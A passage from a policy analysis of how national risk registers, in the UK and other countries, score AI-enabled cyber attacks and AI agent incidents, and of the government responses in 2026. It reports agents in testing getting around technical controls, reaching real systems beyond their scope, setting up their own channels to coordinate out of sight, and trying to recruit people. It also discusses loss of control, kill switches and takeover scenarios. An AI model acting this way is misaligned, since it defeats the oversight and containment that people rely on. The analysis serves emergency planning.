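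The safeguards are also less reassuring than they appear, since attackers have other options. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its explanation was that hacking software had become widely available and attackers could combine it with cheap open models or illegally resold access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. None of the weaknesses involved was new, which also supports the view that AI amplifies existing risks.

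Officials had seen much less only weeks earlier. When an NCSC official warned in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders, there had been no rise in attacks comparable to the surge in software fixes, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On 3 November, the day the NCSC published its annual review, Martin still reported no increase in the exploitation of software flaws to match the number vendors were finding. The reports measure slightly different things, and victims often take weeks to discover and report an attack. But a department that finished its scoring in October would have used evidence that looked out of date by December.

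Forecasts by senior officials also cover about the same period as the register. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, the period the register uses for malicious risks. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) has projections to 2028. The AI minister, Narayan, was more definite about the near future, calling a serious cyber breach in the UK "extremely likely" on 3 November (Stan, 2026, *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is 'extremely likely'*). That can't be read as a likelihood for the draft scenario, because a breach can be serious for one company without affecting anyone's water supply.

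In 2023, officials judged it "unlikely" that generative AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025, which on their scale meant a chance of 25–35%. The forecast held up by the institute's tests, since no model completed even the easier range until April 2026. But it would have been a poor basis for a plan that had to last until the end of 2026.

An official drafting an entry today could not reasonably treat an AI breaking into a well-secured company network by itself as a highly unlikely variation. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) was published with the test results and warned that progress in frontier AI changes the "risk calculus" for every organisation. Success against five essential services in one week is a much bigger claim, and no test has come close to showing it. A score of 3, for a chance of 1–5%, seems defensible,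 but with low confidence and a range of 2 to 4.

### Capabilities that change during the assessment

That score assumes that the next two years will resemble the present, which is hard to believe. In the September statement, Narayan cited the AI Security Institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that trend continued for two years, the length would double 4.8 times, and models could reliably complete tasks about 28 times as long at the end of the assessment period as at the start.

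The estimate has changed over time. When the institute published its first report on AI trends, the UK government said that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months, which would mean an 8-fold increase in two years. In an open letter to business leaders in April 2026, it put the doubling time at four months, which would mean a 64-fold increase over the same period. The five-month figure falls between the two, but Narayan noted that most recent models were well above that trend.

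The danger of an attack changes most when models become able to do the whole job, and much less before or after that, so a 28-fold increase in task length does not make an attack 28 times as likely. Suppose an attack would take a skilled person 80 hours, and models can now manage tasks of 3 hours. If the length doubles every eight months, models will reach only 24 hours after two years. If it doubles every five months, they will reach 80 hours just before the two years are up, and if it doubles every four months, they will get there after about 19 months.

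Defenders also improve, and they can use the same models to find flaws first. The growth in attacks is therefore better treated as a separate assumption. The table starts from a 0.15% chance of a severe attack in the coming month and shows the two-year likelihood if that chance grows at different rates.

| How the monthly chance changes | Chance over two years | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 3.5% | 3 |
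| It doubles every year | 7.5% | 4 |
| It doubles every five months | 25% | 4 or 5 |

The starting figure is invented, but the comparison holds for similar figures. Officials who agree completely about today's risk could give scores of 3, 4 or 5 because they disagree about the trend. Readers can't tell from a published score which trend officials assumed, so an AI entry ought to include it.

Because the assessment process is rolling, officials don't need to forecast two years of AI progress accurately if they agree in advance which events would prompt a reassessment. A model solving the institute's hardest range would be a good trigger, and so would a marked rise in reported attacks. Both happened in the autumn of 2026, after the July register came out.

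The existing cyber entries could cover all of this for AI-enabled attacks. Officials could add a larger variation in which one campaign hits several sectors, and score it separately. It would need a single owner to look across the sectors, but not a new category of risk.

### Scoring an agent that acts unasked

The agent incident is harder to fit into the method, which treats attacks and accidents differently. In the draft, the supplier wants its agents to do routine work and nobody means any harm, as in an accident. But unlike a failed component, the agents may look for another way to finish their task if something blocks it, as an intruder would.

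Chin's paper classifies harm by whether it is intended and, separately, by whether a human, an AI system or a combination of the two causes it. An agent incident is then unintended harm caused by AI. The register doesn't make the second distinction, so its method allows only for a person with a motive or an event with no purpose.

Scoring the agent's "intent" would be a mistake, because there is no established way to measure it and the score could change with the next version of the model or even a different instruction. Officials would do better to treat the incident as an accident when they estimate how often it happens, and as an attack when they assess defences, since defences that stop an accident may not stop an agent that searches for ways around them.

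The choice of category also sets the time horizon, which could move the risk by two columns. Suppose officials think that a severe agent incident has a 3% chance over two years. If they class it as malicious, it scores 3. If they class it as an accident, they have to estimate the chance over five years. That is about 7% at a constant rate, which scores 4, or about 27% if the rate doubles every year, which scores 5.

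Two years is a better assessment period for AI agents than five. Malicious risks get the shorter period because they change quickly, and AI agents plainly do too, whatever anybody's motives are. If task length kept doubling every five months, a five-year estimate would require officials to guess what agents will be like after a dozen more doublings. It would be more consistent to set the period by how fast a risk changes than by whether someone means harm.

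Past records offer very little help in estimating the likelihood. Even if capable agents had been in wide use for three years without causing a national emergency, the annual chance of one could still be as high as about 63% by the usual 95% standard. The summer's incidents show that agents can exceed their instructions and reach real systems, but all of them began in testing or development, so they are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary business use.

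Officials might get a better estimate by counting the tasks that agents do. If businesses gave agents 10 million long tasks a year, and one in 100 million ended in a severe incident, the country could expect one incident every ten years. If the number of tasks grew tenfold and the failure rate stayed the same, it could expect one every year. Companies have some of the necessary data, and the incident analysis that Janjeva and colleagues recommended would help supply the rest. Until officials have those data, they should give a wide range and state that their confidence is low.

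Some incidents will also be hard to classify, even afterwards. An attacker could take over a company's agents, or several firms' agents could interact so that no single one caused the harm. Investigators might need weeks to work out what happened, but hospitals would have to decide within hours whether to trust their records. The entry should therefore describe a response that works before anyone knows the cause.

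The agent incident has a stronger claim to its own entry than the AI-enabled attack, even if nobody can defend its likelihood score very well, because it would lead planners to build things that the existing entries do not. Preparing for an AI-enabled attack mostly requires more of what the cyber entries already cover. Preparing for an agent incident requires a way to stop many agents at once, staff who can run a service without the agents, and a trusted copy of the records. A hospital preparing for a power cut would have no particular reason to arrange any of these.

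## What do the registers change in preparation for AI incidents?

When officials add an acute risk to the register, they also make a lead department responsible for arranging the planning, response and recovery. Officials set planning assumptions, and local resilience forums adapt the scenario to their own areas. According to the Cabinet Office's July 2026 progress report, the COBR Directorate identifies which risks need priority, develops contingency plans for them and coordinates the departments involved.

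Listing a risk on the register does not always lead to an exercise. The government tested its pandemic plans in Exercise Pegasus, but auditors found that it had done only limited testing for space weather, which had been on the register for fifteen years.

AI-enabled cyber attacks get most of this preparation through the existing cyber entries. An incident that AI agents cause without anyone intending it gets much less because it has no entry.

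| | A listed acute risk | A serious incident caused by AI agents, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | One lead government department | Unclear. The AI minister belongs to two departments |
| Scenario | A scored worst case that expert panels have challenged | None published, though the AI risk register has scenarios for loss of control |
| Planning assumptions | Amounts of each consequence to prepare for | None published |
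| Capabilities | General ones, plus special ones where needed | A specialist response capability, in development |
| Exercises | For some risks | None in the plans ministers set out in September |
| Local plans | Forums adapt the national scenario | No published scenario to adapt |

In the progress report, the Cabinet Office discussed AI under longer-term challenges and promised to keep exploring those challenges. It wrote that the government uses the NSRA to develop plans for flooding, pandemics and terrorist attacks.

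### The agent incidents of summer 2026

On 7 September, Narayan told Parliament about incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported over the summer. In each case people gave an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days, and it took consequential actions that they had not intended. Some agents got around technical controls or reached real systems outside their tests. Some set up their own channels to communicate with other agents, and in one case hundreds of agents coordinated this way for several days. A few tried to get real people to do things for them.

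The conditions were unusual. In some cases, testers had deliberately reduced the safeguards. In others, they had misconfigured the test environment or set a task that could not be completed as instructed. They had told some models that they were in a simulation, and those models kept acting as if they were in one after reaching the real internet.

The institute's own incident suggests how a response might go. According to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*, the institute noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. That is fast, but the agents had already been active outside the test's intended scope for some time. The institute also controlled the systems the agents ran on, whereas a hospital whose supplier's agents went wrong might first have to find the supplier's emergency number.

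Narayan announced that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a capability for responding to agent incidents. He did not say how much each would get. The other sums in the statement were for ordinary cyber security, with £210 million for public services and £90 million over three years for the wider economy. Spending more on cyber security is reasonable if attacks are the more likely problem, and it would also limit what a runaway agent could reach.

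The NCSC had already published advice in August for organisations that use agents themselves. It recommended limiting what agents can access, monitoring them and keeping the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). A business that follows this advice can still depend on a supplier that does not.

### The measures of 12 October

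The government went further in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a Cabinet Office press release that accompanied a speech by Narayan. The government said the NCSC and the AI Security Institute would work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It would also look at how organisations could identify and report serious incidents and near misses, and explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks. Unlike the Chronic Risks Analysis and the guide to the July register, the press release specifically mentioned loss of control.

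The argument for new response work was that a major agent incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are set up to handle. The summer's events partly support this. Hundreds of agents acted together for days, which is new for emergency planners, but nobody has yet seen agents disrupt essential services across a whole country.

Speed and reach are also not unique to AI incidents. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 hit organisations around the world within hours. Plans for a digital outage would therefore be a good starting point. But an AI agent may work around the repairs, so the plans would also need a step to confirm that all agents have stopped.

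Members of the House of Lords had proposed a more drastic response, calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The objection in the headline was that British firms would still rely too much on foreign technology. A shutdown could also cause another emergency. If 300 organisations used the same agents for payroll and appointments, switching them off would stop the damage but leave all 300 to do the work by hand. Ministers would need to know beforehand how long those organisations could manage, and anyone preparing a reasonable worst-case scenario would have to consider that question.

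### Why near misses matter

Reporting is the most useful of the October measures for anyone who might later write a register entry. There have been too few emergencies to estimate a likelihood, but near misses could be common enough to count.

If companies reported 400 near misses a year, and investigators judged that the remaining safeguards would also fail in one case in 20,000, the country could expect 0.02 severe incidents a year. That is about a 4% chance over two years, which gives a likelihood score of 3. The one in 20,000 would still be a judgement, but investigators could improve it as they learned which safeguards had stopped each incident. They would not have this evidence if companies kept near misses to themselves.

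Companies have reasons to conceal AI incidents, or at least to delay disclosing them. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that on 12 October Narayan called a major cyber attack on the UK "likely, if not inevitable" and compared it to a recent breach of healthcare systems in Australia. OpenAI agents had caused that breach, and Australia's prime minister complained that the company took far too long to disclose it.

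A reporting duty also has drawbacks. If the definition of a near miss is too broad, companies will send in thousands of trivial cases and investigators may overlook the important ones. If the duty carries heavy penalties, companies may avoid looking for incidents. The government said it would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to comply.

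### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Most of the Bill concerns organisations that an attack could harm. It would tighten the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and firms that manage other organisations' IT. The extension could help with agents, since one supplier's agents may work for hundreds of customers. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face larger fines for breaking the rules.

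A 24-hour limit suits an attack that unfolds over days or weeks, but it may be too long for the kind of incident the government described in October. If an incident began with one affected organisation and the number doubled daily, two would be affected by the deadline, compared with 4,096 if it doubled every two hours. Real incidents won't grow this smoothly, but the possibility of such rapid spread is why responders might need automatic alerts from AI companies as well as written reports from victims.

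On 19 October the UK government tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and stop them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow, so it is not yet clear exactly what companies will have to do.

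Smith (2026), a critic of the government's new clause, interpreted it much more broadly. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* argued that the clause would let ministers regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with very broad discretion to inspect them and test their platforms. The two accounts are compatible, because investigators may need access to a model and its records to find out why an agent ignored its instructions, and a foreign company will often hold both. A power designed for investigating incidents could then become a way of supervising developers, depending on how ministers write the secondary legislation.

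The Bill was in the House of Lords in mid-October and had not become law by the end of November. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the government would pass it. This followed an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. Investigations were continuing, but he thought the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. The Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the government will table another amendment, committing it to review whether the new rules should cover its own services. The Bill might therefore not directly help a department like the DWP.

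### Response plans and rules for developers

Better response plans reduce the harm from an incident but do little to make one less likely. To reduce the likelihood, the government would have to influence how companies build, test and release their models, which it still does mainly through the companies' cooperation.

The UK's system for testing frontier models before release is voluntary. In August Narayan defended it but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In a letter to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but the announcement set no penalty for ignoring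 this request.

Burnham's main proposals on 30 November were also about prevention. He called for an international agreement under which people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how developers managed the risks. He wants to pursue this through the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Such an agreement would probably do more than any local plan to prevent a loss of control, but other countries have yet to negotiate it, so hospitals can't rely on it.

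The register is a poor tool for this kind of prevention. Its scenarios start after something has gone wrong, and its main users are emergency planners, who have no say in how an AI company trains a model. An AI entry could support the case for regulation by showing ministers how much damage an incident would do, but someone other than the emergency planners would have to write the rules.

### Who would be in charge?

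Much of the work now sits close to the Prime Minister. On 24 July, ten days after the register came out, the government launched an AI Taskforce chaired by Patrick Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) presents the Taskforce as a way to put AI at the centre of government, so safety is not its only purpose.

The AI Taskforce's organisers borrowed methods from the government's Covid-19 taskforce, according to *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* (Saran, 2026). Ollie Ilott, a senior official, leads it from a new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). In September the government also appointed Jade Leung as the taskforce's security adviser and as vice-chair of the AI Security Institute (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed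 Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Her dual role should help test results reach the people advising the Prime Minister. Burnham has since created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

This arrangement has an advantage over the usual lead-department model because an incident involving AI agents could affect hospitals, banks and councils on the same day, and no single department could direct all of them. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the Cabinet Office lead preparation for emergencies of that kind.

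But responsibility is also spread across many bodies. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute are working on the response, the COBR Directorate coordinates emergencies in general, and Narayan is a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. The October announcement also came from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. It is still unclear who would decide in the first few hours of an incident whether to tell a company to shut its agents down. A taskforce can also lose influence when a Prime Minister leaves or turns to something else, whereas a register entry keeps its owner until officials remove it.

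In December, the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how government works, considered what Burnham's government could do to get through the risks of AI successfully in *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*. The five areas it proposed for ministers suggest that outside observers think there is still preparation to do, even after the autumn's announcements.

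### Did the register prompt any of this?

In public, ministers gave the incidents and the results of model testing as their reasons. Narayan's September statement cites both at length and never refers to the register or the NSRA. The order of events is consistent with those reasons. In a written answer in June (UK Parliament, 2026), the Cabinet Office described its work with infrastructure operators as preparation for cyber threats, which AI was changing. Officials published the register in July without an AI entry, and the plans for agent incidents became public only after agents had escaped their tests.

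It's harder to tell where officials got the idea of a response capability. The £115 million came from the Defence Investment Plan, and such plans usually take months to negotiate, so officials may have wanted the capability before the summer. Perhaps they had read the loss-of-control scenarios in the AI risk register or something similar in the classified NSRA. Neither document is public, so outsiders can't rule this out.

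A register entry would not necessarily have produced faster action. Hostile cyber attacks have been in the top tier of the national assessment since 2010, but Burnham ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences only after the DWP attack. This fits the Covid-19 Inquiry's finding that officials did not connect risk assessment closely enough to strategy. Agent incidents, by contrast, received funding and a minister's attention within months without any published entry.

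Local responders have gained much less from the autumn's activity. Burnham announced £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A National Cyber Action Plan is due on 9 December. Hospitals still need to be told what to prepare for, and officials could do that without a full register entry or a likelihood score. For example, they could ask every hospital to be able to work for three days without AI agents, and then test whether it can.

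## How do other countries' risk assessments treat AI?

Officials and researchers in other countries also tend to describe AI as making existing dangers worse. The United States has gone furthest in assessing AI as a danger of its own, because Congress asked for a study of catastrophic risks. But the study's researchers declined to say how likely an AI catastrophe was.

| | Scenarios for each risk | How it treats likelihood | Period | Where AI appears |
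|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2026 | Usually one scored worst case | Percentage bands | Two years for attacks, five for other risks | A chronic risk, outside the scored register |
| Netherlands, 2022 | Several within a theme | Bands | Five years | A separate analysis in 2024 |
| Switzerland, 2020 | Three severities, with one plotted | Frequency, or plausibility for attacks | Long-run rate | No entry of its own |
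| Norway, 2019 | Usually one serious event | Estimated for each scenario | Long-run rate | No entry of its own |
| United States, 2024 | Several possible pathways | Numbers only where the evidence allows | 30 years | One of six global threats |

The UK's basic method is common. Australia, Canada and Germany have also compared risks by likelihood and impact, and Norway, like the UK, usually scores a single serious event. The UK's decision to move chronic risks into a separate document without scores is less common. The Netherlands kept slow pressures such as climate change in the same analysis as floods and attacks.

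### Several scenarios in Europe

Switzerland is the best example of a country that describes several levels of severity for each hazard. In its 2020 national risk analysis, the Federal Office for Civil Protection covered 44 hazards and described a significant, a major and an extreme version of each. It then assessed the major version in detail and plotted it on its risk diagram. Swiss planners can therefore read about a scenario worse than the main one, but a minister who looks only at the diagram sees one point for each hazard, much as in the UK.

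Norway's Directorate for Civil Protection published 25 crisis scenarios in 2019, each with a likelihood estimate and a discussion of uncertainty. Neither country devoted a scenario to AI. Both documents came out before ChatGPT, so they are poor evidence of how either government sees AI now.

The Dutch method seems better suited to AI. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network of research institutes, wrote the government-wide risk analysis of 2022, the *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid*. Besides ordinary scenarios, the analysis has categories for "slumbering threats", which build up slowly, and "wild cards", which are improbable surprises. A gradual loss of control of AI could have gone into the first category and a sudden one into the second.

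However, having a suitable category evidently did not lead the analysts to make AI a priority. They chose four subjects that cut across all the others: hybrid threats (hostile acts short of open war), climate change, the energy transition and tensions in society. The date may explain AI's omission, since they were writing in the same year that officials prepared the assessment behind the UK's 2023 register.

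The 2022 Dutch analysis is now four years old, a long time for an assessment of AI, but the Dutch government confirmed in its international security strategy for 2026 to 2030 that it is still part of the government-wide framework. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* (2024) builds on the analysis's findings but does not replace it.

The main Dutch work on AI was *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Heightened threats in a world full of artificial intelligence"), which the country's two intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and its counterterrorism coordinator (NCTV) published in December 2024. The report is organised by the interests that Dutch security policy protects, such as territorial, physical, economic and ecological security. Its subjects include AI in warfare, hackers' use of language models, and Dutch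 dependence on large technology companies and other countries for AI.

The agencies concluded that AI very probably strengthens existing threats, according to Security Management's *AI versterkt bestaande dreigingen voor nationale veiligheid*. UK officials had written something similar a year earlier. One advantage of organising the analysis by interest, compared with the UK's diagram of links between risks, is that it starts from what the country could lose. For instance, dependence on a foreign supplier can threaten the economy without any attack or accident. But a hospital would still need a scenario to test its plans against.

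*Baseline and trajectory of AI*, a study by the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, also says that uncertain timelines make prediction impossible and scenario planning very difficult, but that building scenarios could still help. These views are compatible because a planner can prepare for several futures without knowing which is most likely.

### What Congress asked for

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022. The Act, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale, and an existential risk as one that could end in human extinction. Both thresholds are far higher than the minimum for the UK register's top impact band.

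The Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress within a year, and every ten years after that, on the risks over the next 30 years. Congress asked for expert estimates of the total risk and, "where reasonably feasible and credible", of the risk from each threat, with likelihood and consequences stated separately. It also asked for a list of threats, including very unlikely ones, and for an assessment of whether the risks would rise or fall over the next decade.

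These requirements correct several weaknesses of a register. The UK's entry threshold and short time horizons can exclude a danger before anyone has described it, but the Act requires officials to list even remote dangers. They must also explain what limits their ability to assess a risk and how research could help.

The Act refers to "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies" but doesn't name AI among its examples of threats. The researchers chose AI and synthetic biology to cover this category. The word "accidental" matters because the UK's method has no good place for harm that AI agents cause without anyone intending it.

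A second part of the Act is about planning, and here Congress wrote a worst case of its own. The department has to add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to each of the federal government's joint operational plans. In designing it, U.S. Code provisions require officials to assume that:

- catastrophic incidents have destroyed or disabled several levels of critical infrastructure, possibly including transport, communications, energy, health care and water
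- state and local governments are largely unable to function
- the armed forces can't help much, for example because they are fighting elsewhere

This is harsher than a reasonable worst case, and nobody has to show that it is plausible or estimate its likelihood. It also applies whatever the cause, so a planner who followed it would prepare to feed and treat people after an AI catastrophe without having to predict how one would happen. But such a plan wouldn't cover how to stop an AI system that was still causing damage.

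### Asteroids have a rate and AI does not

RAND, a research organisation that runs a centre for the Department of Homeland Security, carried out the assessment. The first report to Congress had been due by December 2023. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the unclassified literature on six threats. The table shows what they wrote about the likelihood of some of these threats. The last column converts their rates into the chance of at least one event in 30 years, assuming constant rates.

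| Threat | Likelihood in the assessment | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 30 metres wide, able to devastate a city | Once in about 100 years | 26% |
| Asteroid about 300 metres wide, able to devastate a country | Once in about 100,000 years | 0.03% |
| Asteroid about 3 kilometres wide, with global devastation | Once in about 10 million years | 0.0003% |
| Volcanic supereruption | Once in about 15,000 years | 0.2% |
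| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Not calculable |
| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Not calculable |

The asteroid figures come from craters and telescope observations, so they don't depend on what people believe about asteroids. The 26% figure also overstates the danger to cities, because most small asteroids would hit the sea or empty land. Under the UK's 2019 entry threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year, the supereruption would qualify, the 300-metre asteroid would be right at the threshold, and the largest asteroid would be a hundred times too rare. Officials can't judge whether an AI catastrophe would qualify until somebody estimates its annual probability.

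Willis and colleagues had two reasons for not centring their work on probabilities. The first is that there is too little evidence, since AI catastrophes have never happened and there is little rigorous modelling of them. Structured expert estimates can sometimes fill such a gap, but the researchers thought these would probably be inadequate for a very new risk and would not give them much confidence in the results.

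Their second reason is that numbers make unlike things look comparable. A rate from the geological record and a guess about how companies will behave can both be written as percentages, but they don't mean the same thing. The researchers think putting them side by side would obscure more than it clarified.

They used "deep uncertainty" to describe situations in which analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how the main forces interact, what probabilities to use, or how to value the outcomes. All three are in dispute for AI. The danger also depends on decisions people have yet to make about safety and use, so forecasting AI risk partly involves forecasting policy.

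The researchers described each threat instead of scoring it, covering how a catastrophe could come about, its effects, what could prevent it and how good the evidence was. These descriptions resemble scenarios but do not have to settle on one version. The researchers then charted the threats by geographic extent and quality of evidence, whereas the UK uses impact and likelihood. They placed "unaligned artificial general intelligence", roughly a system with broad human-level ability and the wrong goals, separately from AI's effects on existing risks.

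That chart would be useful in a register, since the UK's summary matrix doesn't show how good the evidence is. But quality of evidence can't replace likelihood, because there can be excellent evidence about a danger that rarely occurs.

### The probabilities that remained

The researchers did report other people's estimates. In surveys of machine learning researchers in 2016 and 2022, the median answer was a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. A similar survey in 2019 produced 2%. In another study, 80 participants, including 32 AI experts, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%.

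Taken literally, that last figure is about 25 times the 30-year chance of a supereruption and more than 16,000 times that of the largest asteroid. The comparison is rough, since the definitions of catastrophe differ and many of the participants had a background in studying existential risk. But even if the 5% were a hundred times too high, the corrected figure of 0.05% would still be more than 150 times the figure for the asteroid. A very unreliable estimate can therefore still help rank risks, provided its likely error is smaller than the gap between them. Willis and colleagues would presumably answer that nobody knows how large the error is.

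The same problem arises with nuclear war. The assessment quotes specialists' estimate of a 3.4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 and a 0.83% estimate from superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The researchers endorsed neither figure. They had better evidence on the effects of nuclear weapons than on those of AI, but they had no true probability for either risk.

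Their own conclusions about AI weren't entirely neutral on likelihood, however. They found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over and disempower humanity in the next 30 years, and called such scenarios thought exercises. They also found too little evidence that AI's effect on existing dangers would lead to a global catastrophe in that period. Strictly, these findings mean only that nobody had demonstrated the danger, as one would expect with a new technology whether or not the danger was real, but a reader could easily take them to mean that the chance is low.

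The treatment of trends has a similar problem. One table in the assessment lists AI risk as "increasing" over the next decade, but the text says that uncertainties make it hard to determine the change with any confidence. Perhaps the direction seemed clearer than the size. A planner would want to know which judgement to rely on.

These conclusions also date from 2024, before the agent incidents and hacking tests of 2026. Investigators have now observed some of the early steps in these scenarios, so a new assessment could no longer describe the subject as purely philosophical. The incidents and tests came nowhere near a global catastrophe, though, and they don't show how likely one is.

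### Can a country plan to recover from AI?

For each threat, the researchers listed ways to make it less likely, interrupt it, reduce the harm and recover. Preventive measures included building safer systems and pausing development until safety protocols exist. To interrupt a developing threat, people could oversee AI decisions in high-risk areas, monitor systems after release and keep the ability to roll them back.

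They left the space for reducing the severity of AI's effects blank and marked response and recovery as "not applicable". They reasoned that AI could lead to catastrophe by so many undefined routes that reviewing ways to recover would be impractical. For nuclear war, by contrast, they suggested stockpiling food and medical supplies and arranging for government to continue.

This goes too far, because the assessment's own AI chapter describes attacks that cause widespread power cuts and market losses too rapid for people to reverse. Hospitals need generators in a power cut, and regulators can plan how to halt trading, even if nobody knows which AI system will be responsible. Stored food would be as useful after an AI catastrophe that stopped deliveries as after a nuclear war.

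The objection is stronger for a permanent takeover, because there might be no recovery to plan. But that is one outcome among many, and the researchers thought AI would mainly amplify existing dangers. If so, recovery plans for those dangers should also apply to AI. The Act's planning rules also support this, since they specify the losses but not the cause.

Other American researchers have since taken that approach. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a May 2026 briefing by the Federation of American Scientists, recommends incident reporting, crisis response and backup systems on the grounds that even well-governed systems will fail. It still identifies limited evidence as a central problem. It recommends that the government track a few early signs of change, such as how long AI can work on its own, and decide beforehand how to respond to each. That would be especially useful under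 a law that requires a new assessment only once a decade.

### What happened after the assessment

The Act also required officials to write the catastrophic-incident strategy, test it in a national exercise within a year and then report to Congress within a year of the exercise. It is unclear whether they have completed any of these steps. RAND has continued to study AI catastrophes, with more attention to remedies. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a study, with 24 American experts, of which measures would make a catastrophe less likely.

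In March 2025 President Trump signed the White House order *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), which called for a National Resilience Strategy. It told officials to review preparedness policies with the aim of moving away from an all-hazards approach, meaning general preparation for any emergency. It also gave them 240 days, until mid-November 2025, to produce a National Risk Register. It is unclear whether they met the deadline.

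The President's national security adviser oversees the register with the director of the budget office, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. The order requires the register to quantify "natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure and the numbers to inform federal budgets. A few months earlier, RAND's researchers had argued that any such number would deserve little confidence for some of the gravest risks. A register that needs figures for budgeting may favour risks with plenty of data, such as storms and floods.

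The wording could also exclude AI accidents. An AI agent that locks hospital staff out of their records because it misunderstood a task is neither natural nor malign. Officials could interpret the phrase broadly, but the 2022 Act had avoided the problem by explicitly covering accidental threats.

The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) followed in June. Mary Scott Nabers' *White House plan targets stronger infrastructure, disaster preparedness* (2026) describes it as a shift from preparing for every possible threat to spending on the most significant ones. This is a reasonable response to limited budgets, but it makes the choice of risks more important than in the UK, where preparing for common consequences gives some protection against emergencies that nobody listed. If the US does not list AI incidents among its priorities, it may have less general capacity to respond to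 them.

Communities in the US can look up their level of risk in the National Risk Index, the federal government's established public tool. The index covers only natural disasters, so it doesn't address AI. GAO's *Disaster Risk*, an audit from September 2026, recommends improvements to the index.

### Severities, horizons and instructions

Describing risks at several severities hasn't yet led any of these countries to say more about AI. The Swiss analysis is too old to be a fair test, and the Dutch analysts could include unlikely and slow-moving dangers but did not make AI one of their cross-cutting subjects. Several severities would still help a government that had decided to write an AI entry, because the impact of an incident caused by AI agents could plausibly fall anywhere on the UK's scale. Describing three versions of the incident would show this better than giving one score with a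 wide range.

Assessments that look further ahead have covered AI somewhat better. The American assessment looked 30 years ahead and gave AI a 16-page chapter, four times the length of the UK's entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis. It also discussed human disempowerment, which the UK entry omits. But the main reason for this coverage was probably that Congress had told officials to consider emerging technologies and include unlikely threats, so the researchers could hardly have left AI out. When they looked 30 years ahead, they found no compelling evidence of a takeover.

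The Dutch case also suggests that it matters who gets the task, since the government learned more about AI from agencies that set out to study it than from its general risk analysis. Five countries are too few to prove this, and governments that worry about AI may be more likely to commission such work.

A special study can go out of date because nobody has to update it. The UK can revise an entry in its register whenever the evidence changes, whereas the next American assessment under the 2022 Act isn't due until December 2033.

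## How do worst-case planning and cost-benefit analysis rank the same AI measures?

Worst-case planning and cost-benefit analysis can rank the same two AI measures in opposite orders. A planner working from a reasonable worst case prefers the measure that would help most in that scenario, while an economist prefers the one that removes the most expected harm for its cost. Most of the expected harm may come from an outcome that the planner has left out.

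### How each procedure works

For a cost-benefit analysis, the economist works out the expected loss twice, once without the measure and once with it. A measure can make a bad outcome less likely, less costly or both, and it passes if

(sum of probability × loss without the measure) − (sum of probability × loss with it) > cost

The left-hand side is the expected benefit. If two measures cost the same, the one with the larger expected benefit ranks first.

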